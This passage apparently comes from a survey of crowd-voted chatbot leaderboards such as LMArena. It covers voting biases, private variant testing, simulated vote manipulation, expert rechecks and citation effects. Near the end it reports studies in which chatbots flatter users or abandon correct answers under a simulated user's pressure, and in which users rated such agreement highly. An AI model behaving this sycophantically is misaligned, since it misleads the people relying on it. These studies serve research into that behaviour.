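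Vote records can't show how much of the effect is bias, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. Whatever led a model to write more may also have made its answers better. A proper test would pad an answer without changing its content, then show voters either the original or the padded version at random. In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run such randomized trials. The adjustment also treats all voters as having the same average preference for length, which is probably wrong. In August 2025 Arena went back to the unadjusted fit for its search ranking after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

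### How few votes can change the leader

Another way to test a ranking is to find how few deleted votes would change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, using 57,477 votes that Chatbot Arena had released. Deleting two of them changed the top-ranked model, and deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

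Trying every possible pair of votes would have taken more than a billion fits, so Huang and colleagues instead estimated how much each vote in the dataset contributed to the gap between two models with close scores. They deleted the votes that contributed most, then refitted the scores exactly to check whether the order had changed. The refit rules out false positives, but the method can still miss fragile rankings.

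Both deleted votes were losses for the second-place model, GPT-4-1106-preview, one to Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and one to StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Such upsets have a large effect because a vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to how surprising it is. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so it takes 19 expected wins to make up for one upset. Huang and colleagues showed the two comparisons to GPT-5.1, which rated both votes as out of line with what a typical user would prefer.

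This result is less serious than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, and deleting two at random would almost never change the leader. The leader was also only just ahead, and a confidence interval would have shown that its lead was uncertain. When the researchers ran the same check on almost 110,000 professional basketball games, they found that deleting 17 would change the top team, but few people would conclude from this that basketball results are meaningless.

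Still, some rankings held up much better than others:

| Ranking | Votes deleted to change the leader | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web development) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones, and experts cast the votes in this dataset. Huang and colleagues think the questions and the experts probably explain why its ranking is stable. They may be right, but the dataset also covers only six models, and a leader with fewer close rivals is less likely to lose first place. To make crowd rankings steadier, Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are and sending specialized questions to people who can judge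 them.

### Who votes, and on what

Some votes are close to random. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 135,634 votes that LMArena collected between April and July 2025. In more than a thousand of them, the whole prompt was a greeting such as "hi there". The two replies were almost certainly similar, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, although they could have declared a tie. Users also asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry", a popular question for showing that chatbots make simple mistakes.

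Since July 2025, Arena has limited how many votes it counts on the most frequently repeated prompts, which excludes about 10% of all votes. Since September 2025, it has also dropped votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. Random votes that remain pull all the scores closer together, which makes real differences harder to see, but they don't favour any particular model.

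The choice of topics matters more, because it favours some models. Jung and colleagues had a language model describe the subject of each prompt, then sorted the descriptions into 400 groups and combined these into broader categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. They infer that software developers and people who work with AI are overrepresented among the voters. This is likely, but a prompt is weak evidence of who wrote it, since people in other jobs may also want help with a website. The share had not fallen by November 2026, when Arena classed 3.1 million of its 9.2 million text votes under software and IT services.

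Arena can also change the mix of prompts by changing the site. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of single-model conversations into comparisons between two models, and in May it began counting the resulting votes. Arena reported that these conversations contain longer and harder prompts and more programming. A model's score could therefore change even if the model and voters' tastes stayed the same.

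Model rankings differ by task. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth in IT之家's table for general text and first for web development, though with a different reasoning-length setting. Gemini 4 Carbon was first for text and fourth for web development. Arena also publishes rankings for particular occupations and for what it calls expert prompts, which make up only 5.5% of the total. A law firm would do better to consult the legal ranking than the overall one, if the legal ranking has enough votes.

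Many languages have too few votes to rank models precisely. In December 2025, Arena's French ranking contained 52,096 votes spread over 178 models. The first-place model had 179 votes and a margin of error of 47 points either way, and Arena estimated that its true rank was between first and 38th. The French government runs a blind voting site, compar:IA, partly to collect more comparisons in French. Its visitors choose to take part, as Arena's do, so they may not be typical of French speakers.

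### Asking a chosen sample

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project by Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid research. The project recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants chose their own topic and wrote at least three messages, each sent to two anonymous models at once. They then said which model was better overall and on four narrower questions, such as how well it reasoned and how much they trusted it.

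The statistical model behind the ranking extends Bradley-Terry. It gives each chatbot one overall strength, plus an adjustment for each group, and keeps the adjustments small unless the votes clearly support larger ones. A vote from a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat helps estimate three adjustments. Petrova and colleagues then weighted the groups by their share of the population in the census, so that the overall ranking would reflect the two countries' populations rather than the people who happened to sign up.

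Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best liked. Preferences varied most with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

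Ranks exaggerate small gaps here too, and many of the lower-placed models were statistically indistinguishable, so some of the 2.8 places must be noise. But each of the 22 groups supplied a similar number of comparisons, between 1,848 and 2,636, so noise doesn't explain why age moved the ranks about twice as much as ethnicity or politics.

People were also much more likely to declare a tie when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety (65% of the time) than when asked for an overall winner (about 10%). Perhaps most conversations gave them no reason to distrust either model. If so, overall votes contain very little information about safety, however many people vote.

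Magistral's rankings also show how far two crowds can disagree. Petrova and colleagues placed it just below their top two, in a group with xAI's Grok 4. In Arena's table of November 2026, the same version of Magistral was 293rd of 427 models and Grok 4 was 160th. Prolific's participants were paid, had longer conversations and came from two countries, while Arena's volunteers ask many programming questions. The two projects may also have run the models with different settings, and they treat style differently. Neither set of votes shows which of these differences matters most.

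A representative sample gives each group its proper weight in the average but doesn't remove disagreement. By early 2026 HUMAINE had grown to 174,000 votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) counted the votes on 15 of its models and found 14,266 from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest, so pooling all the votes would give the largest group about ten times the influence. The same paper found that groups within LMArena's data often disagreed about which of two models was better.

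### Automatic judges that learned from the crowd

Collecting thousands of votes takes days, but developers want to compare versions of a model within hours, so they often use an automatic judge, a strong language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. Arena offered a convenient way to check whether such a judge was any good. If the judge ranked models in much the same order as Arena's voters did, its designers could present that as evidence that it worked.

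Agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking has served as evidence for two widely used tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Early versions favoured long answers, so its designers added a length-controlled version, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They counted its closer agreement with Arena's ranking in its favour. LMSYS in turn cited length-controlled AlpacaEval as a precedent for style control. Arena-Hard also takes its prompts from Arena, using automatic selection to find challenging ones.

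A judge can pass this check by sharing the crowd's weaknesses. Suppose Arena's voters like confident answers and seldom check deadlines. A judge with the same tendencies will reproduce their ranking almost perfectly. A more careful judge, which marked down the tenant's warm reply for its wrong deadline, would agree with the voters less and so do worse on the check. Developers who then train their models to score well with the approved judge are training for the crowd's taste, even if the public never sees the answers.

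There is some evidence that this happens. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared LLM judges' preferences with results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of tests with more concrete standards, and found no correlation. The judges may have picked up a taste for style from their own training and not from Arena, so the finding doesn't show where that taste came from. It does mean that leading both Arena and a test validated against Arena is not two independent pieces of evidence for a model's quality.

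Language model judges don't make the top of the ranking much more stable. Huang and colleagues also examined a version of Chatbot Arena in which a language model cast the votes, and deleting nine of the 49,938 votes was enough to change which model ranked first.

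## Audits and simulations of private testing and vote manipulation

A company can raise its Arena ranking without any dishonest votes by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of letting a few large companies do this and of giving those companies more data than their rivals. They used about two million votes, gathered from several sources, and Arena's published rankings from January 2024 to April 2025, which covered 243 models from 42 developers. Arena rejected most of the charges.

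Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Cohere's open model Aya Expanse appeared in fewer comparisons than closed models did, and they disclose this in the paper. Their position also gave them evidence that outsiders lacked, including 43,729 votes on Cohere's models and nearly 200,000 prompts that Arena had sent to those models. Arena also had a stake in the findings, since it depended on people trusting the ranking.

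### Private variants

From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues sampled about 150 comparisons a day on the live site and counted the models that appeared under codenames. They attributed 27 to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They found 16 more from Meta in the separate ranking for questions about images, and none from academic labs. The attributions are approximate, and 14 codenamed models remained unidentified. They acknowledge that the timing favoured a high count for Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and that other companies may test more variants before their own launches.

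Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies test more because they build more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. In March 2024, Arena had published rules for testing unreleased models, although Singh and colleagues had called the policy undisclosed. But Arena also promised in its reply that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, so a small lab that had read the existing rules might well not have known that this was allowed.

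Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began before the period their sample covers. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. They argue that no company develops a new model in a week, so Google was probably testing several at once. That is plausible, though the dates don't show how many models it was testing.

### The best of 27

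If a company enters 27 identical variants with independent scores and publishes the highest score, that score is, on average, two standard errors above the true value. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. According to Singh and colleagues, it is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes when the opponents are equally strong.

| Votes per variant | Standard error (points) | Average gain from publishing the best of 27 |
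|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 30,000 | 2.0 | 4 |

A model with a 13-point lead over another wins about 52% of the votes between them, a difference few users would notice. But scores at the top of the ranking are so close that 13 extra points would have moved the model ranked tenth in November 2026 up to third.

Arena ran its own simulation of identical variants, starting from real Arena data, and described it in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. In its reply, Arena put the gain at around 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. For the same case, the calculation behind the table gives 14 points, and Singh and colleagues give 18 in an appendix, using an approximation that slightly overestimates the gain. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about identical variants. However, Arena assumes at least 3,000 votes per variant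 in its note, while its current policy requires only 1,000, and the gain from luck is larger with fewer votes.

Arena mainly disputed a claim in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing could add 100 points to a model's score. It said the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. The paper's text now gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although a summary box still gives 100 points from ten. Gains of this size require variants that differ in how much voters like them.

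In practice, the variants' true scores usually differ because developers try out different training data and settings. Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. After 3,000 votes each, the highest of 27 scores would be about 42 points above the average. About four of those points would be due to luck. The other 38 would remain no matter how many new votes were collected, because voters do prefer that variant.

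Singh and colleagues count all 42 points as bias. In its technical note, Arena counts only the part due to luck, because it considers helping developers choose their best model part of a benchmark's purpose. Arena is right that the other 38 points aren't a statistical error. But the winning variant is better at winning votes, possibly because it writes longer answers. In scores not adjusted for style, the effect of length that LMSYS measured is large enough to produce all 42 points without any improvement in content.

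Unequal access to private testing makes this worse. If a rival's variants were 30 points better on average, but it had to choose one without seeing any votes, it would usually finish behind the company that tested 27. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a weaker family of models with private testing against a stronger family without it.

In March 2025 they also tried it on the live site, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models landed between them. Arena objected that the scores gave no evidence of a difference because their margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is true, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck. Two differing versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B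 scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

Hays and colleagues point out that private testing gives a model no advantage from luck if Arena calculates the public score only from votes cast after release. If Arena pools 3,000 private votes with 3,000 new ones, about half of the 13-point advantage remains. Arena's policy is to label such a score preliminary until enough new votes arrive, but the policy doesn't specify whether the earlier votes stay in the calculation.

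### Who gets the data

Arena sends each visitor's prompt to two models, so a company that runs its own models receives every prompt they answer. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data by counting the comparisons its models took part in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs. Developers whose models ran on another company's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data on their models. Private variants also bring in data, and when Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

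The sharpest dispute over these numbers was about the share of data that went to open models, which the two sides defined differently. Arena objected that the paper put this share at 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only models under fully open licences and leaves out open-weight models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose licences may restrict their use. Singh and colleagues now report 8.9% for 41 fully open models and 29.7% for 83 open-weight models, for a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Closed models received the remaining 61.4%.

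Some models also appeared far more often than others. On 28 February 2025, OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 was in 34 of the 100 comparisons that Singh and colleagues sampled, while no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3% in a day. These are each company's highest daily rates, so, like the best of 27 scores, they tend to be higher for companies with many models. Still, chance can't explain 34 out of 100. Arena said it favours the best models, whoever made them. That may be good for visitors, but it also gives the leading companies more data, which could help them stay ahead.

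Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by the spring of 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of closed models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open ones. The difference is modest, and at least part of it probably arose because Arena favored showing top-ranked models, which were mostly closed.

A retired model's score can go out of date because the prompts keep changing. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would never have got full credit for it. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect with four models and two tasks. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% of the time on the second. Halfway through, most of the matches moved to the second task, which suited D. If D had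 already retired, it ranked too low, and the order of the other models changed as well.

A second simulation divided seven models into groups that were rarely or never compared with each other, and the fitted ranking misplaced four of the models. Both simulations used invented win rates, so they show that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Arena's. Arena gives extra weight to votes on pairs it seldom shows, but weighting can't supply votes on new prompts for a retired model.

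### Training on Arena's conversations

To test how useful Arena data is for training, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Each copy received the same amount of training, but a different share of its data came from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The copies then answered the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

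| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" improvement in the paper's abstract. Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human votes. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. But that correlation comes from models trained in the ordinary way, and it may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts as the test. If human voters had produced the same win rates, the gain would have been worth about 200 points on Arena's scale, and nobody has shown a gain close to that size.

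Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of Arena's prompts and not skills it could use elsewhere. But the experiment shows only that Arena data made the model much better at prompts like Arena's, as judged by GPT-4o, without raising its MMLU scores. A multiple-choice exam like MMLU can't measure whether a model has become better at explaining things or following instructions, so some of the gain could be useful to real users.

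Recent Arena data may also let a company see some test prompts in advance. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena already had a safeguard against duplicate prompts, so some of these repeats may have counted for less in the ranking.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered was not the one it released, so more votes would only have made the unreleased version's score more precise. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an unnamed company that tested 27 private variants and then put a model in second place, which matches what the full paper reports about Meta.

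Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for people to inspect. In the statement Willison reproduced, the company also complained that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers." Meta apparently thought the rules allowed the entry.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later went further, telling the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was inclined to criticize, and he was talking about Llama 4's benchmarks in general, but his remark fits what was already public about the Arena entry.

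When Arena ranks a model shortly before its public release, its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) now requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. Anyone can check this for an open model by running the download, but for a closed model Arena has to rely largely on the company's word. The same document let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. This option could have made a ranked model behave differently from the one that customers use, and a later version of the document no longer mentions it.

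### What else Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations: publish every score, including those of private variants; limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time; retire open and closed models at equal rates; choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty; and list every retired model.

Arena accepted the last of these. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena introduced a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025 and promised to publish every vote behind the ranking from 1 July, so that outsiders could reproduce it. Arena's newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* is vaguer and mentions releasing "a fraction" of the data.

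Arena did not adopt the first two recommendations. Developers still receive the results of private tests in confidence, can withdraw a variant, and face no fixed limit on how many they enter. Arena does limit the total amount of private testing. Every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of comparisons must include only public models, so private variants can fill at most 40% of the places in comparisons.

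In its 2025 reply, Arena also promised that if a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would label the model's score provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes. The current policy applies to every privately tested model, however many variants the company tested, but requires "enough" fresh votes without giving a number. Arena can choose to discard early votes, as it did in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four specialized rankings using only votes cast since the start of that month.

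### Simulated manipulation

Everything so far assumes that voters are honest. In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues calculated how far a manipulator could move each of 55 models in a public file of just over 100,000 Arena votes. They tried three tactics and a combination of two of them.

| Tactic | Size of the manipulation | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Voting to help one model, even in comparisons between its rivals | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
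| Choosing prompts on which the model does relatively well | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Entering copies of a model whose presence helps it | Up to 10 copies | 15 places |
| Entering copies and choosing prompts | Both | 45 places |

Choosing prompts that favor a model is hard to condemn or detect, because every vote can be sincere. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when prompts were added in a single language it did well in. Someone who speaks that language could have the same effect on a smaller scale just by using the site.

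Entering copies usually moved a model up between one and seven places, although one model rose from 19th to fourth. Combining copies with chosen prompts moved only nine of the 55 models up more than ten places. As with honest cloning, models just below a cluster of close rivals rose most easily.

Fleisig and colleagues also checked whether models shift each other's ranks without manipulation. They removed one family of models at a time and recalculated the order of the rest. The presence of a single family could move another model by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some, but not all, of these shifts.

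The number of votes needed to manipulate a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes it contains. Moving a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the votes in the file. At that rate, it would take about 185,000 votes in Arena's main text ranking of November 2026, but only about 1,000 in the French ranking of December 2025. A small group could cast 1,000 votes, but casting 185,000 would take a large and well-hidden operation.

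For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not test these methods on a live site. Their main results on voting assume that the manipulator knows which models are being compared, although blind voting is supposed to hide this, and that no safeguard catches the manipulated votes. Arena's policy restricts the ranking to models entered by the companies that made them. A company wanting to enter copies of someone else's model would have to break that rule or build a similar model itself.

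They built on several studies from 2025. Wenting Zhao and colleagues, and separately Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, examined voters who recognize a favoured model and vote for it. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, co-authored Huang's study, so the company has known about the problem for some time. Rui Min and colleagues then showed that votes on comparisons between other models can also help the favoured model.

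### Money on the outcome, and known cases

People who bet on model rankings, like developers, have a motive to manipulate them. Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year* describes a prediction market that pays out according to Arena's scores, with a tie for first place counting as a yes. Another market, on whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter the ranking with at least 1,530 points, had attracted $77,500 in trading. A third, on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026, had attracted $1.81 million. A bettor can gain as much from a few points at the right moment as from a large lead, regardless of the model's quality.

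A motive and a workable method don't prove that anyone has rigged the votes. Singh and colleagues could not investigate whether anyone had, because Arena removes suspicious votes before it releases data. Arena reported no vote fraud in its changelog between late April and late October 2026, but the log mostly lists new models and changes of method, so a case could easily have gone unmentioned. The documented cases of gaming in this literature involve the models that developers entered: Meta's customized Maverick and, on a very small scale, the identical copies that Singh and colleagues entered as an experiment.

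### Defences

Arena already blocks bots, limits how many votes can come from one internet address, and drops votes from people with abnormal voting patterns. Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring voters to log in with a verified account and looking for people whose votes always benefit the same model, since an honest voter's choices should sometimes hurt it. They also suggest stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting, which lets a manipulator skip the comparisons that don't matter. These measures would make manipulation harder, but a group that shared the work, or a person who cheated on only some votes, would still be hard to catch. Compulsory accounts might also drive away the casual visitors whose votes Arena wants.

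To limit manipulation through chosen prompts, they propose sorting prompts into groups and giving each group a fixed weight, so that a flood of prompts in one language can't dominate the ranking. But a manipulator could choose a different kind of category. When they grouped prompts by features such as creativity or the need for specialist knowledge, chosen prompts still moved models by up to 14 places. Arena would also have to decide how much each group should matter. If every language counted equally, a few dozen people writing in a rare language could have as much influence as everyone who writes in English.

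The simplest defence against copies is to refuse several similar models from one company, though this would also stop a company from entering two versions that differ in ways customers care about. The harmonic variant of the Bradley-Terry fit, which gives more weight to wins by highly placed models, doesn't require anyone to decide which models are too similar. It cut the largest gain from entering copies from 15 places to eight. But the average gain when each model had its most helpful copies rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so copying would still help a company that only wanted to move from fourth place to first.

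## Votes checked against facts, experts and later outcomes

Even with manipulated votes blocked, honest voters sometimes pick the worse answer. To find out how often, researchers have asked experts to recheck votes, compared answers with the sources they cite, and measured how people fared after taking a chatbot's advice.

### Experts recheck the votes

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students, serving as experts, recheck a sample of Arena votes, and the students agreed with the voters between 73% and 83% of the time. Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the votes are decent, but the choice of models could explain much of the agreement. Every comparison included GPT-4-Turbo, which then led the ranking, and both voters and students usually preferred it. Voters chose it over Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, and one student did so 89% of the time. At those rates, the voters and that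 student would have agreed on about 75% of comparisons even if their choices were otherwise unrelated, and they actually agreed on 73%.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Observed agreement | Agreement expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
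| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

The last column is a rough calculation that ignores ties. Voters and experts clearly agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was the better model. But they agreed little more often than chance about which comparisons Llama-2-13B had won. Voters did better on GPT-3.5-Turbo, where one expert agreed with them more often than with the other expert. The sample was small, so gaps of a few points may be noise.

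Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the voters' shortfall to mistakes and overlooked factual errors. A ranking can still be correct despite these errors, because voters only need to recognize the better model on average. A reward model has to predict which of two answers is better, so it depends much more on voters judging individual answers correctly.

Experts agreed with voters less often in a newer check. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied a section of Arena for models that search the web before answering. Three experts reviewed 100 of its votes and agreed with 68% of those that weren't ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. Miroyan and colleagues point out that an expert who disagrees with a voter isn't always right, because only the voter, who wrote the prompt, knows what they wanted from it.

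Surge AI judged Arena's voters much more harshly, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. One voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI sells human-labelled data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters do poor work. It doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes or who rechecked them. If they were ordinary choices between two answers, 48% agreement would mean that Arena's voters do no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the other two checks. Surge AI may have picked unusually close comparisons or counted ties as disagreements.

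### Citations and confident errors

Voters may take a citation as a sign that somebody has already checked the answer, rather than use it to check the answer themselves. Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes in the spring of 2025 and found that answers with more citations tended to win. They then tested whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. A language model split the answers into claims, read the cited pages, and labelled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.

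Miroyan and colleagues added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley-Terry fit, much as LMSYS had done with length. Supporting citations had an effect of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, which means one extra unit of either raises an even chance of winning to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

Voters apparently gave an answer almost as much credit for irrelevant citations as for sound ones. This is only a correlation, and a thorough answer can include more citations of both kinds. In some of the irrelevant citations, the model had drawn a conclusion that the cited page didn't quite state. The study therefore suggests that few voters opened the links, but it doesn't show that they preferred false answers.

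Researchers who vote on scientific answers seem harder to impress with length or extra citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions and could open the sources. An answer whose sources were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win. Having more citations in total lowered an answer's chance by 3.5 points, and length made no significant difference. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhD-level training showed the same pattern and also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

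These findings conflict with Search Arena less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues held the variety of sources constant, so an answer with more citations mostly cited the same sources again, which casual voters might dislike too. They also didn't check whether the sources supported the claims. Still, the researchers' votes give no sign that adding citations is an easy way to win. Hou and colleagues gave the same SciArena comparisons to four language models, which couldn't open the sources. All four favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers did. The same increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models and by 1.8 with the researchers. A developer who replaces expert voters with such a model may therefore reward answers even more for appearing to draw on many sources.

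Confident wording can also hide errors, though the main evidence is now old. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and paid crowdworkers to mark factual errors. They checked these marks against their own careful annotation of 300 answers. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, but missed more in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. A separate group rated assertive answers higher for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68.

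Hosking and colleagues also found that a general impression of a reply could affect judgments of its factual accuracy. They sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply that a model had written to a different question. The crowdworkers correctly called it irrelevant, but they also rated it as less factual, even though relevance has no bearing on whether a statement is true. One weakness of the study is that the people testing the hypothesis also set the standard. The models, such as Falcon and Llama 2, are also long out of date.

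A small check suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found factual claims in 12 of 50 responses, and at least one error in nine of those 12. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a figure that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Twelve responses are far too few to estimate how often voters are fooled, but the comics expert was clearly better placed to spot an error than someone asking about an unfamiliar subject.

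### Preferring an assistant that agrees

Sycophancy is harder for voters to notice than a wrong date because they already believe what the model is agreeing with. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people sometimes preferred answers that agreed with them even when those answers were no more truthful. Naveed and Fain looked for a similar pattern in a recent model, GPT-5.4-mini. They tested it with no extra instructions and with three different standing instructions, which told it to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly agreeable, or to be strongly agreeable.

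All four versions answered 53% to 54% of ordinary exam questions correctly. Naveed and Fain then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for wrong answers. By the end, the version told to be accurate still gave the right answer to 82% of questions, the default version to 60%, and the strongly agreeable version to 9%.

They also had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accurate version 3.7 for respect and the strongly agreeable one 4.5. Participants were also less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other, and trusted it less than the default. A developer choosing by these ratings would have rejected the version that best resisted false claims.

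The participants didn't knowingly prefer falsehoods, though. They were discussing matters of opinion, so they had little chance to see the accurate version's main advantage, and they may have disliked its tone more than being disagreed with. It is also unclear whether they lost anything by preferring the other versions. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people revise emails with feedback from one of the versions. Those who used the accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with seven to nine for the rest, but a language model's grades for the final emails showed no significant difference in quality.

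Agreement can do more harm in a personal quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a web forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were afterwards to apologize or put things right.

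In the live conversations, people whose chatbot took their side felt 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were two to three times as large in the imagined disputes. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants still rated this chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They also called it objective or fair about as often as the other chatbot, which helps to explain why the problem didn't show up in their ratings.

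The other chatbot in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The experiment therefore compares a flattering chatbot with a condemning one, and a neutral chatbot might have had an effect somewhere in between. A 9% lead in quality is rather small against a chatbot told to condemn every user. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and users who had done nothing wrong might have been better off with the flattering chatbot. Nobody followed up to see who apologized, either.

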